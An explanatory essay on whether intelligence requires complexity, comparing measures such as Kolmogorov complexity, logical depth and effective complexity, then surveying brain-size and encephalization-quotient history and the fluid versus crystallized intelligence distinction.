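# Does greater intelligence require greater complexity?

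## The claim, and the difference between complexity and information content

Many people assume that a more intelligent system must be more complex. Human brains have far more neurons than mouse brains, and programs that hold conversations are vastly larger than those that add up a column of figures. Some arguments about God rest on this assumption, holding that a mind able to design the universe would have to be at least as complex as the universe. Biologists relied on it when they ranked animals by brain size. It also supports an argument that a computer program shut off from the world could never make itself more intelligent, because nothing inside a closed system can raise that system's complexity.

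Whether greater intelligence requires greater complexity depends on what "complexity" means. People use the word to mean the number of a system's parts and how they fit together, the length of the shortest description that would specify the system, or, more loosely, the amount of data it holds. These quantities can differ for the same object, sometimes by a factor of hundreds.

### Four strengths of the claim

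Someone who says that intelligence requires complexity may mean any of four things, and different evidence would refute each.

The *floor claim* is that no intelligent system can be simple. One simple system that clearly learns and solves problems across many kinds of task would disprove it. A philosophy paper, *Intelligence as the Capacity to Overcome the Complexity of Information* (2025), defends the floor claim, arguing that anything intelligent must have high structural and functional complexity. It relies on a revised principle from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. According to this "Law of Requisite Complexity", only a complex system can model, control and adapt to a complex environment, and ideally the system should be at least as complex as its surroundings. The law is only as precise as the measure of complexity it uses. By some measures, an environment of pure noise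 has the highest possible complexity, yet it contains nothing to model. Shane Legg proved a theorem that supports a similar conclusion for one measure of complexity and one narrow task, predicting sequences.

The *increment claim* is that each gain in intelligence needs some gain in complexity. Comparing two individual systems proves little, because many systems carry useless complexity. Instead, let m(L) be the least complexity of any possible system whose intelligence is at least L. This minimum can never fall as L rises, since any system that reaches the higher level also reaches the lower one. Under the increment claim, m(L) rises whenever L does. To refute it, one would have to find a range of L over which m(L) stays constant. The increment claim could fail while the floor claim held, if intelligence required some minimum complexity but later gains required no more.

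The *correlation claim* is only that, among known animals and machines, the more intelligent ones tend to be more complex. A fair sample in which intelligence and complexity were unrelated, after controlling for factors such as body size, would undermine this claim, but single exceptions do not. Even a strong correlation would not show whether intelligence requires complexity or merely tends to occur with it.

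The last claim, the *sufficiency claim*, is that complexity alone is enough to produce intelligence. Few people defend it in this form, though fiction often relies on a similar idea when a large enough computer network starts to think. One complex thing without intelligence refutes the claim. The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, points out that a dead body, a book and a fossil all strike people as complex, yet none of them does anything. A brain shortly after death is another counterexample, because it still has nearly all its cells and connections but no longer thinks.

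### What counts as intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems across many kinds of task, including new ones. Stored knowledge is the facts and skills already acquired. Someone who has memorised an encyclopedia may still be unable to solve an unfamiliar puzzle. The distinction matters because storing facts takes space, and people can easily mistake an argument that knowledge needs space for an argument that intelligence does.

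Psychologists measure human intelligence with batteries of tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, trace the method to Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test had thirty short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. The modern Stanford–Binet test covers stored knowledge as well as fluid reasoning, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists extract a common factor, called *g*, from these correlations. Raven's matrices, in which the subject picks the shape that continues a pattern, depend heavily on *g* and hardly at all on knowledge.

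The 2025 philosophy paper calls general human intelligence a myth. Its evidence is that intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability correlate at between −0.07 and −0.03. But conscientiousness and emotional stability are personality traits, and *g* is based on correlations between different mental tests, which these figures don't measure.

Animals are harder to test. An experimenter cannot tell a rat what the goal is and has to steer it with food, so the result depends on both the rat's ability to work out what the task is and its ability to solve it. Rats also learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so tests designed around human eyesight would underestimate their ability. Researchers therefore use batteries of simple tasks that test memory, association, pattern generalisation and counting.

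Researchers usually measure machine intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. But as Legg and Hutter observe, remembering digits and doing arithmetic once looked like hallmarks of human intelligence and are trivial for a computer, and brute-force search is nearly enough to play chess well. IQ is also unsuitable, because it ranks a person against a human population, and machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. So no agreed scale covers children, crows and chatbots together. Anyone who tests the correlation claim has to test it within one group or defend a scale that spans several.

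### Parts, bits and programs

*Structural complexity* is how many parts a system has, how many kinds of part, and how many connections between them. For a system drawn as a network, it is the triple (N, k, E), where N is the number of nodes, k the number of node types and E the number of links. There is no standard way to combine the three numbers into one, and a system can score high on one and low on another. A heap of sand, for example, has an enormous N, a tiny k and no lasting links. The counts also depend on whether the parts are atoms, cells or organs.

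*Information content* is the amount of data a system holds or could hold, in bits, whatever use it makes of them. The concept comes from the engineer Claude Shannon. In Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states and log₂ 2^N = N. That is storage capacity. Shannon's other quantity, entropy, applies to a source that emits messages x with probabilities p(x):

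H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Shannon entropy sets a lower limit on the average number of bits needed to transmit a message from a source. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, so a million tosses carry about 470,000 bits. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. So, as Warren Weaver wrote in his introduction to Shannon's theory, a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

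*Kolmogorov complexity*, or description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The object has to be something that one can write as a string of binary digits x. If U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p in bits, then

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Gregory Chaitin asked the same question in an early paper on the subject: how long is the shortest program that calculates a given binary sequence? A string of a million ones has a very low K, since "print 1 a million times" is a short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the chance that a sequence of n coin tosses has a program at least c bits shorter than n is below 2^−c. When c is 20, that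 chance is less than one in a million.

No general procedure computes K. A short program for an object proves that its K is low, but proving that K is high is nearly impossible. Chaitin showed that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L and cannot prove that any particular string has K greater than L. Finzi and colleagues say L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. If "complex" means "high K", a short program for an intelligent system would refute the floor claim, but nobody could prove that a particular large system has no short program. The statistician Cosma Shalizi jokes in *Complexity Measures* that discussions of complexity introduce Kolmogorov's measure and then dismiss it as useless in practice. That is a little harsh, since any file compressor gives an upper bound on K.

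The definition refers to a particular machine U, and a program written for one machine will not usually run on another. Suppose V is a second universal computer. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, which is a program of some fixed length c. With this interpreter in front of any program for V, U produces the same output as V. Hence, for every x, K on machine U is at most K on machine V plus c. The same argument with the machines swapped gives a bound in the other direction. The two values therefore differ by at most a constant that depends on the two machines but not on x.

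The constant can be large. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string with a K of a million bits, but for a small object it can matter more than everything else. An engineer could build a universal computer with a built-in chess program that starts to play when the input is a single 1. On that machine, the chess program has a K of one bit. Saying that an intelligent system has a short description therefore means something only if nobody chose the machine with that system in mind.

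### Depth and regularity

Kolmogorov complexity (K) is a poor measure of the complexity people admire in an organism or a watch, because a sequence of random coin tosses typically has close to the highest K possible for its length. Two later measures are meant to capture that kind of complexity better.

Bennett published *logical depth* in 1988. It is the computing time needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it. In the notation of Bennett's lecture *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (2018), the depth of x at significance level s is

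D_s(x) = min{ T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s }

where T(p) is the running time of program p, and p* is the shortest program that produces p itself. The condition after "and" does the important work. Without it the fastest program would nearly always be one that contains x verbatim and prints it. If x has some hidden regularity, that printing program is itself compressible, and the condition rules it out. A string of ones is shallow, since a short program prints it at once. Coin tosses are shallow too, since nothing shorter than printing them exists. A fossil is deep, in Bennett's view, because the only plausible route to it is a long evolution. An old rock may not be, if a computer could recapitulate its long and uneventful history quickly.

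Depth depends on the machine more than K does. Running times on different universal computers typically differ by a small polynomial, so a computation that takes t steps on one might take t² + 4t + 23 on another.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced *effective complexity* in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996). In a later paper Gell-Mann and Lloyd describe it in plain words as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. The random details do not count. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned this into a formal definition by imagining a scientist who looks for a theory of the data x. A theory is a probability distribution E over strings. It has a description length K(E) and an entropy H(E), which stands for everything that the theory leaves to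 chance. A good theory makes x a typical outcome, and its total K(E) + H(E) exceeds K(x) by no more than a small allowance Δ. The effective complexity of x is the K(E) of the simplest good theory:

𝓔(x) = min{ K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a good theory is "a million independent tosses, 90% heads". The theory's entropy is about 470,000 bits, but its description is very short, and only the description's length counts toward effective complexity. Ay and colleagues prove that incompressible strings of length n have an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n plus smaller terms, or roughly 20 bits for a million digits. They also prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length, and that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must also have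 astronomical logical depth.

The weak point of effective complexity is the line between regular and random. James McAllister, in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that a string has no unique effective complexity, because investigators with different interests will sort its features differently. The formal version partly bears this out. Ay and colleagues let the scientist declare certain properties important, so that any acceptable theory has to account for them, and adding such requirements tends to raise the effective complexity. McAllister rejects effective complexity as a measure of information content because of this dependence on the investigator. A milder conclusion is that any figure for effective complexity has to come with a statement of what counted as a regularity.

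### Four objects compared

We can compare a million random bits, the first million binary digits of pi, a million bits of English text and a working chess program. At eight bits per character, the English text is 125,000 characters long. The chess program is *Toledo Nanochess*, whose source code is about 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits. Its author reports that it plays a reasonable game for its size and has beaten some bigger programs in tournaments. The same author's smaller *Toledo Atomchess Game* takes 326 bytes of machine code, though OSSBlog's *Chess in a Few Bytes* notes that the smallest chess programs, including this one, leave out some of the rules.

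| | Random bits | Digits of pi | English text | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural complexity | a million symbols of two kinds, no links | a million symbols of two kinds, no links | 125,000 characters, tied together by spelling and grammar | about 2,000 characters, forming a few routines that call one another |
| Storage used | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | about 16,000 bits |
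| Entropy of the source | 1,000,000 bits | zero | well under 594,000 bits | zero |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 1,000,000 bits | a few thousand bits at most | about 330,000 bits at most | about 16,000 bits at most |
| Logical depth | low | possibly high, unproven | probably high, unmeasured | low if tightly packed |
| Effective complexity | about 20 bits, plus small terms | a few thousand bits at most | unknown, depends on what counts as regular | tiny if tightly packed, more if "plays chess" counts as a regularity |
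| What it does | nothing | nothing | nothing without a reader | plays chess |

Entropy is a property of a source, not of a single string, so a process that can only emit pi has zero entropy, as does one that can only emit a particular chess program. Yet the digits of pi look random to anyone who does not recognise them. Finzi and colleagues build their paper on cases like this. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed of k bits into a long string of n bits. The output's entropy is k and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k plus a constant, but an observer with realistic computing time can do no better than treat the string as nearly n bits of randomness.

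For English, the figure of 594,000 comes from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, which allows at most log₂ 27, or 4.75, bits per character. The true entropy is lower because English has statistical patterns, such as E being more common than Q and TH more common than XP. Ordinary file compressors use these patterns to shrink plain English to about a third of its stored size. The compressed size plus the fixed length of the decompressor gives the upper bound on K.

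Bennett says that a later stretch of pi's digits might be deep, but that nobody has proved it. If the first million digits are deep, they are deep only compared with simple printing, since a modern computer calculates them in well under a second. English text, like a fossil, would count as deep because it is hard to see how it could arise without a long history of organisms and speakers.

The chess program, compressed to its shortest possible form, is an incompressible string, since otherwise it could be made shorter still. Such a string is effectively simple by the theorem of Ay and colleagues, and shallow by Bennett's argument, so on both measures the program is in the same class as a sequence of coin tosses of the same length. We can avoid this result by requiring any theory of the string to account for the fact that it plays legal chess. The program's effective complexity can then rise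 by about the length of a statement of that requirement. This illustrates McAllister's complaint, because the extra complexity comes from the investigator's interest in chess.

Of the four objects, random bits tie for the most storage and have clearly the highest entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, but they do nothing, so the sufficiency claim is false on all three measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a person who swallows a bucket of random bits, which raises their Kolmogorov complexity but not their ability to do mathematics. The only one of the four objects that can do anything plays chess, and it uses the least storage. This doesn't refute the floor claim, because chess is a single skill and falls far short of general intelligence. It does show that something can score low on these measures and still be competent at a task people once regarded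 as a mark of intellect.

### Short programs, large results

A short program can also produce something intricate. In the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, a rule of a few lines switches each cell in a grid on or off according to its neighbours. The rule produces several kinds of moving objects from simple starting patterns, and these objects collide and interact in predictable ways. The structural complexity of the grid's contents can grow for a long time while their Kolmogorov complexity barely increases, because the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps are always enough to reproduce them.

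Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. If the laws of physics fit into about 500 bits (his guess, for the sake of argument), then a program of about that length generates every galaxy, brain and library that ever exists, so the universe has a K of about 500 bits. The Earth alone has a far higher K than the universe that contains it, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it. No count of parts could give this result, since a part cannot have more parts than the whole. He also considers a simulated evolution that runs for a trillion years and prints out the winning organism. However elaborate the winner is, its K is no greater than the program's.

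Something close to this has happened in practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess, Go and shogi better than any human by playing against itself. It started with no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure, both simple to describe. Finzi and colleagues remark that Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov's both seem to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, which they regard as plainly wrong. They propose a new measure, epiplexity, for observers with limited computing time. It is based on the program P that, among all programs that run within a time limit T, minimises |P| plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with P's help. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits count as randomness. On this measure, computation can create new structure, because an observer who cannot rerun a long calculation has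 to learn its results as patterns.

Training took AlphaZero's neural network from random moves to superhuman play without changing its connections or its number of adjustable values, so its structural complexity and storage capacity stayed the same. Its Kolmogorov complexity rose very little, provided that the training used pseudorandom numbers, because the rules, the learning procedure, the seed and the number of training steps are enough to regenerate the final values. Its logical depth may have risen enormously, because the known way to get from that short description to the finished network is to carry out all the training, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. AlphaZero plays only three board games, but the pattern does not depend on that limit. Whether the network became much more complex as it became more intelligent therefore depends on which measure of complexity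 is used.

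## Brain size as a measure of mind, 1762 to 1973

People ranked animals by intelligence long before anyone could test it, usually on a single ladder with worms near the bottom and humans at the top. In 1878 the American psychologist John Bascom set out to trace the "grades of intelligence" through the entire animal kingdom, according to *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology*. A ladder fits evolution badly because living species are the tips of a branching tree, and a rat is not a stage on the way to a monkey. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made this objection in 1969, and Brodbeck and Brodbeck (2015), in *It's just evolution*, cite later psychologists with similar complaints. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, the dominant school of comparative psychology still treats intelligence as a quantity that varies continuously from species to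 species.

Ranking animals by mind suggested ranking them by brain size. Aristotle claimed that humans have the largest brain of all animals in proportion to their size (quoted in Mahon, 2024, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*). The claim is false because smaller animals have relatively larger brains, a pattern that the Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller stated in 1762 and biologists now call Haller's rule. The brain makes up 0.07–0.18% of an elephant's body and 2–2.5% of a human's, according to *A Review of Effects of Environment on Brain Size in Insects*. The figure is 8.33% for hummingbirds and 15% for *Brachymyrmex*, a genus of tiny ants, as *The scaling and allometry of organ size associated with miniaturization in insects* reports.

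*Exceptional Changes in Skeletal Anatomy under Domestication* gives two likely reasons why smaller animals have larger brains relative to their bodies. Any body, however small, needs a minimum amount of nervous tissue to function. A small body also has more surface relative to its volume, so it has relatively more sensory cells, and the brain has to process their signals.

Haller's rule is only a tendency. A mouse's brain is about 1–1.6% of its body weight, a smaller share than in humans. The insect review suggests that this exception may arise because humans are more intelligent than mice. But that explanation assumes that a relatively large brain means greater intelligence, which is what comparisons of brain size are meant to test.

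### Weighing human brains

In the second half of the nineteenth century, most scientists thought brain size was a good indicator of intelligence. Much of the debate took place in the Société d'Anthropologie de Paris, which the anatomist Paul Broca founded in 1859. Broca compared the brain weights of people grouped by ethnic origin, sex and occupation, and concluded that "distinguished" white European men were the most intelligent. Francis Galton, the statistician who promoted eugenics, later claimed that Cambridge students who graduated with honours had larger brains than those who did not. Mahon doubts that Galton's measurements were rigorous.

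Broca's worst problem was that he had no measure of intelligence. Binet's test was still decades away, so he used social rank and occupation as proxies for ability, and those categories already reflected the prejudices of the time. Body size was another problem. *The Human Brain*, a journal note of 1844, had reported that men's brains are heavier than women's on average but slightly lighter in proportion to the body, so which sex ranks higher depends on whether one uses absolute or relative weight. Age was also a problem. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals, &c*, a medical news column, reported that old men tend to have a somewhat smaller skull cavity than middle-aged men. Two groups of different ages could therefore differ in average brain size without differing in ability.

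Individual cases could not settle the question, because either side could find brains that supported it. According to the 1844 note, the brain of the naturalist Georges Cuvier was a third larger than ordinary. But an item in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals, &c* reports that a murderer named Lhuissier, supposedly of below-ordinary intelligence, had a brain of 1,496 g, when the average for a healthy man was about 1,346 g. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* (Cairó, 2017) gives Einstein's cranial capacity as 1,230 cm³, well below the adult average. Even Gustave Le Bon, who ranked races by skull volume, conceded that their averages hardly differed, according to a summary of his work in *Physiology* (1878). Modern brain scans do show a weak correlation between people's brain volume and their test scores.

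In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin said he thought that the large size of the human brain relative to the body, compared with a gorilla's, was closely connected with human mental powers. He also cited Broca's finding that skulls from nineteenth-century graves in Paris were larger than skulls from twelfth-century vaults, by a ratio of 1,484 to 1,426. But he admitted that some very ancient skulls, such as the Neanderthal one, were large, and he denied that skull volume could accurately gauge the intellect of any two animals or any two men.

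Darwin's best example was the ant. Ants have varied instincts, mental powers and affections, yet their cerebral ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells that serve as their brain, are smaller than a quarter of a small pin's head. Darwin called the ant's brain "perhaps more marvellous than the brain of man". He still thought relative size mattered, because ants and their relatives have ganglia many times larger than those of beetles, which he considered less intelligent.

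So Darwin accepted the correlation claim, at least for size, but rejected any exact version of it. The ant shows that a tiny brain can support varied behaviour, but not that a simple one can, because even a brain a quarter the size of a pin's head has room for a great many parts. Much of what Darwin admired in ants was also instinct, which is closer to stored knowledge than to general intelligence.

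### Why neither weight nor proportion works

Human brains are far from the heaviest. Mahon gives weights of up to 9,200 g for a sperm whale's brain, up to 6,000 g for an elephant's and 1,350–1,400 g for an average human's. Gorillas and oxen behave very differently, but both have brains of about 500 g. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* notes that a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, although the cow is no smarter. The usual explanation is that large bodies give their brains more routine work, because they have more touch-sensitive nerves, larger retinas and more muscle fibres.

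Dividing brain mass by body mass looks like the obvious correction, but it corrects too much. The brain is about 2% of body mass in humans and can reach 10% in shrews and small rodents. A little algebra shows why small animals win. Suppose that brain mass E grows with body mass M according to a power law,

E = k · M^a

where k is a constant and the exponent a lies between 0 and 1. The ratio of brain to body is then

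E / M = k · M^(a−1)

Because a − 1 is negative, this ratio falls as M rises. If a is 2/3, for example, an animal 1,000 times heavier than another has a brain 100 times heavier, so its ratio is one tenth of the lighter animal's, regardless of either animal's mental abilities.

### From the power law to the encephalization quotient

Otto Snell, a German psychiatrist, proposed a power law of this kind in the early 1890s, and the Dutch anatomist Eugène Dubois developed it. They used M^a to account for body size and treated the remaining factor, k, as a sign of how far the brain had developed. Dubois called k the coefficient of cephalization.

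Dubois applied the coefficient to fossils he had found on Java in 1891 and 1892, an ape-like skullcap and a human-like thigh bone that lay some 15 metres apart. He assigned both to an upright ape-man, *Pithecanthropus erectus*, now *Homo erectus*, but his colleagues disputed whether the bones came from an ape, a human, something in between or different individuals. Dubois calculated that the creature's coefficient was about half that of modern humans and double that of apes, which put it in the middle. The result was uncertain because he had to estimate both brain and body size from a few bones. He also revised his estimate of the skull's capacity from 700–750 cm³ to 850–900 cm³, which raises k by about a fifth.

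Later fossils complicated attempts to infer intelligence from skull size. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain volume of around 430 cm³, roughly that of a great ape. Yet it made sophisticated tools, according to Mahon.

Harry Jerison of the University of California, Los Angeles, turned the coefficient into the *encephalization quotient*, or EQ. Cairó dates the formula to the late 1960s, and Jerison set out the full case in a book of 1973. EQ is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body size, with both masses in grams:

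EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The exponent 2/3 comes from geometry. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, and 8^(2/3) is 4. A brain that grows with the 2/3 power of body mass therefore grows in proportion to the body's surface. The factor 0.12 comes from measurements of mammals and sets the average EQ at 1. An animal's EQ is its value of k, calculated with a = 2/3, divided by 0.12.

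For a human with a 1,350 g brain and a 65,000 g body, the calculation starts with the cube root of 65,000, which is about 40.2. Squaring that gives about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of 194 g. The actual brain is about seven times as heavy, so the EQ is about 7.

The same method works for other mammals. The brain masses in the table below come from Mahon. The Etruscan shrew's body mass, 1.8 g at the lightest, comes from *Effects of Brain Size on Adult Neurogenesis in Shrews*. The body masses of the elephant and the mouse are calculated by dividing their brain masses by the highest brain shares of body mass in the insect review, 0.18% and 1.6% respectively.

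| | Brain mass | Body mass | Brain as share of body | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 65,000 g | 2.1% | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Elephant | 6,000 g | 3,330,000 g | 0.18% | 2,680 g | 2.2 |
| Mouse | 0.5 g | 31 g | 1.6% | 1.2 g | 0.4 |
| Etruscan shrew | under 0.1 g | 1.8 g | under 5.6% | 0.18 g | under 0.6 |

If the brain makes up 0.07% of body weight, the lowest share for elephants, the body would weigh about 8.6 tonnes and the EQ would drop to 1.2. Published values for elephants run from 1.1 to 2.4, so the rough calculation is about right. EQ solves both earlier problems, since the elephant no longer outranks the human, and the shrew, whose brain is smaller than expected for its body size, falls to the bottom with the mouse.

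### Capuchins, gorillas and the choice of exponent

BuzzFeed News describes EQ as the measure that at last put people at the top. This is weaker evidence for EQ than it sounds, because scientists already expected humans to rank first and were dissatisfied with brain weight and proportion precisely because those measures did not show this. The order in which EQ ranks the other animals is a fairer test of the measure.

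Capuchins, small monkeys from Central and South America, have EQs of 2.4 to 4.8, while gorillas and chimpanzees have EQs of 1.5 to 3. By this measure a capuchin should usually be more intelligent than a gorilla. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, report that the two species' abilities run in the opposite direction. In Robert Deaner's 2007 comparison of primates, gorillas came fifth and capuchins eleventh, and absolute brain size predicted ability better than size adjusted for the body, according to Discover's *What Are the Smartest Primates?*

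Evidence from capuchins gives EQ some support. *Comparative anatomy of the encephalon of new world primates* notes that tufted capuchins have an EQ close to a chimpanzee's and behave in complex ways, often comparable to those of chimpanzees. The gorilla's low EQ is harder to defend.

Much of the trouble comes from choosing the exponent. Jerison used 2/3, and others have used values from about 0.55 to 0.8. Scientific American uses 3/4, so a muskrat 16 times heavier than a mouse should have a brain 8 times heavier. At 2/3, its brain should be only about 6.3 times heavier. The choice matters more as the difference in body size grows. With the masses in the table, a human's k is about twice an elephant's at an exponent of 0.55 and more than five times as large at 0.8. The human EQ also depends on the comparison group. Magielse and colleagues give it as seven relative to other mammals and three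 relative to other primates.

Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that no exponent is right for all mammals, because each group has its own line relating brain size to body size. Simians, the group that contains monkeys and apes, are mostly larger than insectivores such as shrews and also have larger brains for their size, so a single line through both groups is too steep. The smallest-brained insectivores fall above it and the largest-brained simians fall below it, which makes those simians' brains look smaller than expected. Gorillas have among the largest brains of any simian, so a steep line will tend to underrate them.

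Van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, looked within species for a better way to find the slope. They chose primates whose males and females differ greatly in size and drew a line between the average female and the average male, assuming that the sexes are equally capable. Their best estimate of the exponent was about 0.27. At that slope, a male twice as heavy as the female has a brain only about 1.2 times as heavy, whereas under Jerison's formula it should be 1.6 times as heavy. His larger body alone would therefore make his EQ about a quarter lower than hers.

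The lower exponent also largely corrects the gorilla's low score. A gorilla weighs at least 20 times as much as a capuchin, so changing the exponent from 2/3 to 0.27 multiplies its score relative to the capuchin's by at least 3.3, roughly enough to close the widest gap between their published EQs. Van Schaik and colleagues found that their measure fits studies of primate cognition better than EQ does, and they advise against using EQ for primates, and presumably for other mammals and birds.

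Their slope is meant for animals with the same body plan and gives odd results for others. It would put the elephant ahead of the human again in the table. Its low exponent makes only a small correction for body size, so the primate ranking moves back towards a ranking by brain size alone. Neither result gives biologists a single scale for all mammals.

### What a brain's weight leaves out

All these measures begin with the mass or volume of a brain, neither of which is one of the three counts that make up structural complexity. Brain size doesn't reliably indicate the number of parts either, because nerve cells are larger and more thinly spread in some brains than in others. Skull capacity is an even less direct measure, because a skull also holds fluid. Cairó mentions that people with hydrocephalus, an abnormal build-up of fluid in the brain, can have large brains and low intelligence.

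Brains of similar size can also consist of different proportions of the same parts, which weighing the whole brain doesn't reveal. Willemet found that simians had, on average, about twice as much neocortex as carnivores such as lions, bears and foxes with a medulla of the same size. The neocortex is the layered outer sheet that supports complex behaviour in mammals, and the medulla is the lowest part of the brain. Proportions also vary among whales. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, takes up 14% of the brain in killer whales and 7% in sperm whales, according to Magielse and colleagues.

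In species with larger brains, the cortex is divided into more distinct areas, many with specialised functions. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this division, which researchers long took for a hallmark of intelligence, may have more to do with wiring. In a larger brain, each cell can connect to a smaller fraction of the others, so cells with similar functions have to cluster together, with fewer long connections between clusters. If Changizi is right, a cow's brain could have more specialised areas than a mouse's simply because it is bigger, without the extra complexity making the cow more intelligent.

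## Knowing much and reasoning well, in psychology and early AI, 1943 to 2019

Psychologists who tested adults in the 1930s and 1940s found it hard to treat intelligence as a single quantity, as rankings of animals by brain size do, because a patient could lose one mental ability and keep another. In 1943 Raymond Cattell, a British psychologist working in the United States, divided adult mental capacity into two kinds. *Fluid ability*, which is close to general intelligence, is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, whether new or familiar. People rely on it for problems they have never met before, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar pattern. *Crystallized ability*, which is close to stored knowledge, consists of habits of judgement that a person built up long ago in a particular field and can now use without fresh insight, for example to define a rare word.

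*Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) uses the two men's letters to show that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had already presented the same idea at a meeting in September 1941, under the names "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Cattell was there, and in his published paper he credited Hebb with two thirds of the theory, though he later maintained that they had reached it independently.

Hebb's evidence came from brain surgery patients. One 27-year-old had an IQ of 83 before a surgeon removed tissue from both frontal lobes, and 94 afterward. Another man, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles. Hebb concluded that part of adult intelligence is a store of solutions to common problems, which can remain after the mental ability that created it declines.

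### Age and brain damage

According to *Crystallized and fluid intelligence of university students with intellectual disability*, fluid ability peaks in the early twenties and then declines, while crystallized ability increases into the sixties. In one of the first large studies, described in *Cognition in Healthy Aging*, the psychologists Jones and Conrad gave 1,191 people aged 10 to 60 a test that the US Army had given to recruits in the First World War. Age made little difference to scores on arithmetic, synonyms and general information, but more difference to scores on number series, verbal analogies and following directions. Scores on the "common sense" questions also differed greatly with age, which doesn't fit the theory if common sense comes from experience.

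Comparing people of different ages on one date confuses ageing with upbringing, since the older ones usually had less schooling. Following the same people for decades avoids that problem, but *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* points out that people improve with practice at the tests and many drop out. It also warns that the two labels may mislead, because memory and speed fall steeply with age too, yet look statistically distinct from fluid ability. In long-term studies, according to *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences*, a single factor shared across abilities accounts for 39% of the variation in how people's scores on any one test change, a large share but less than half.

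Even with these reservations, a typical 60-year-old knows more than they did at 25 but is worse at solving unfamiliar problems. A brain's information content can therefore grow while its fluid ability declines.

Brain damage separates knowledge from reasoning more sharply. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested 227 patients with a stroke, tumour or similar damage on one side of the brain, and 165 healthy people. They tested fluid ability with twelve of Raven's matrices. They tested knowledge by having people name pictures and read aloud irregularly spelled words, which a reader has to know already to pronounce correctly.

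| | Healthy people | Frontal damage | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 165 | 146 | 81 |
| Raven's matrices, out of 12 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Word reading, on an IQ scale | 107.0 | 105.5 | 108.2 |
| Picture naming, out of 30 | 20.9 | 19.7 | 20.2 |

Only the patients with frontal damage reasoned significantly worse than healthy people, and damage on the right side did more harm than damage on the left. The right frontal group averaged 6.5 out of 12, about 0.9 standard deviations below the healthy group. The three groups did not differ significantly on word reading or naming.

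But part of this pattern follows from the study's design. The researchers chose healthy people whose word reading resembled the patients', and they left out patients with serious language problems. So the study shows that people with frontal damage can reason worse than healthy people who know about as many words, but not that frontal damage generally spares word knowledge. The size of the difference in reasoning is less certain. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports a gap of about half a standard deviation between frontal patients and healthy people on a fluid test, and no difference between patients with left and right frontal damage.

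### Why people who reason well tend to know more

Still, people who score high on fluid tests tend to score high on crystallized ones. Some of this correlation comes from the tests themselves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that many tasks, such as naming as many words as possible from one category, require both abilities.

Cattell had a deeper explanation, now called *investment theory*. People invest their fluid ability in learning, so those who have more of it learn more from the same lessons. They then keep that knowledge when their fluid ability declines. In a letter to Hebb, Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living organism once reached. The theory fits Hebb's finding that brain damage early in life reduced both verbal and non-verbal abilities, whereas damage in adulthood could leave vocabulary high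 while other abilities were low. An injured child has trouble acquiring the knowledge that an injured adult already has.

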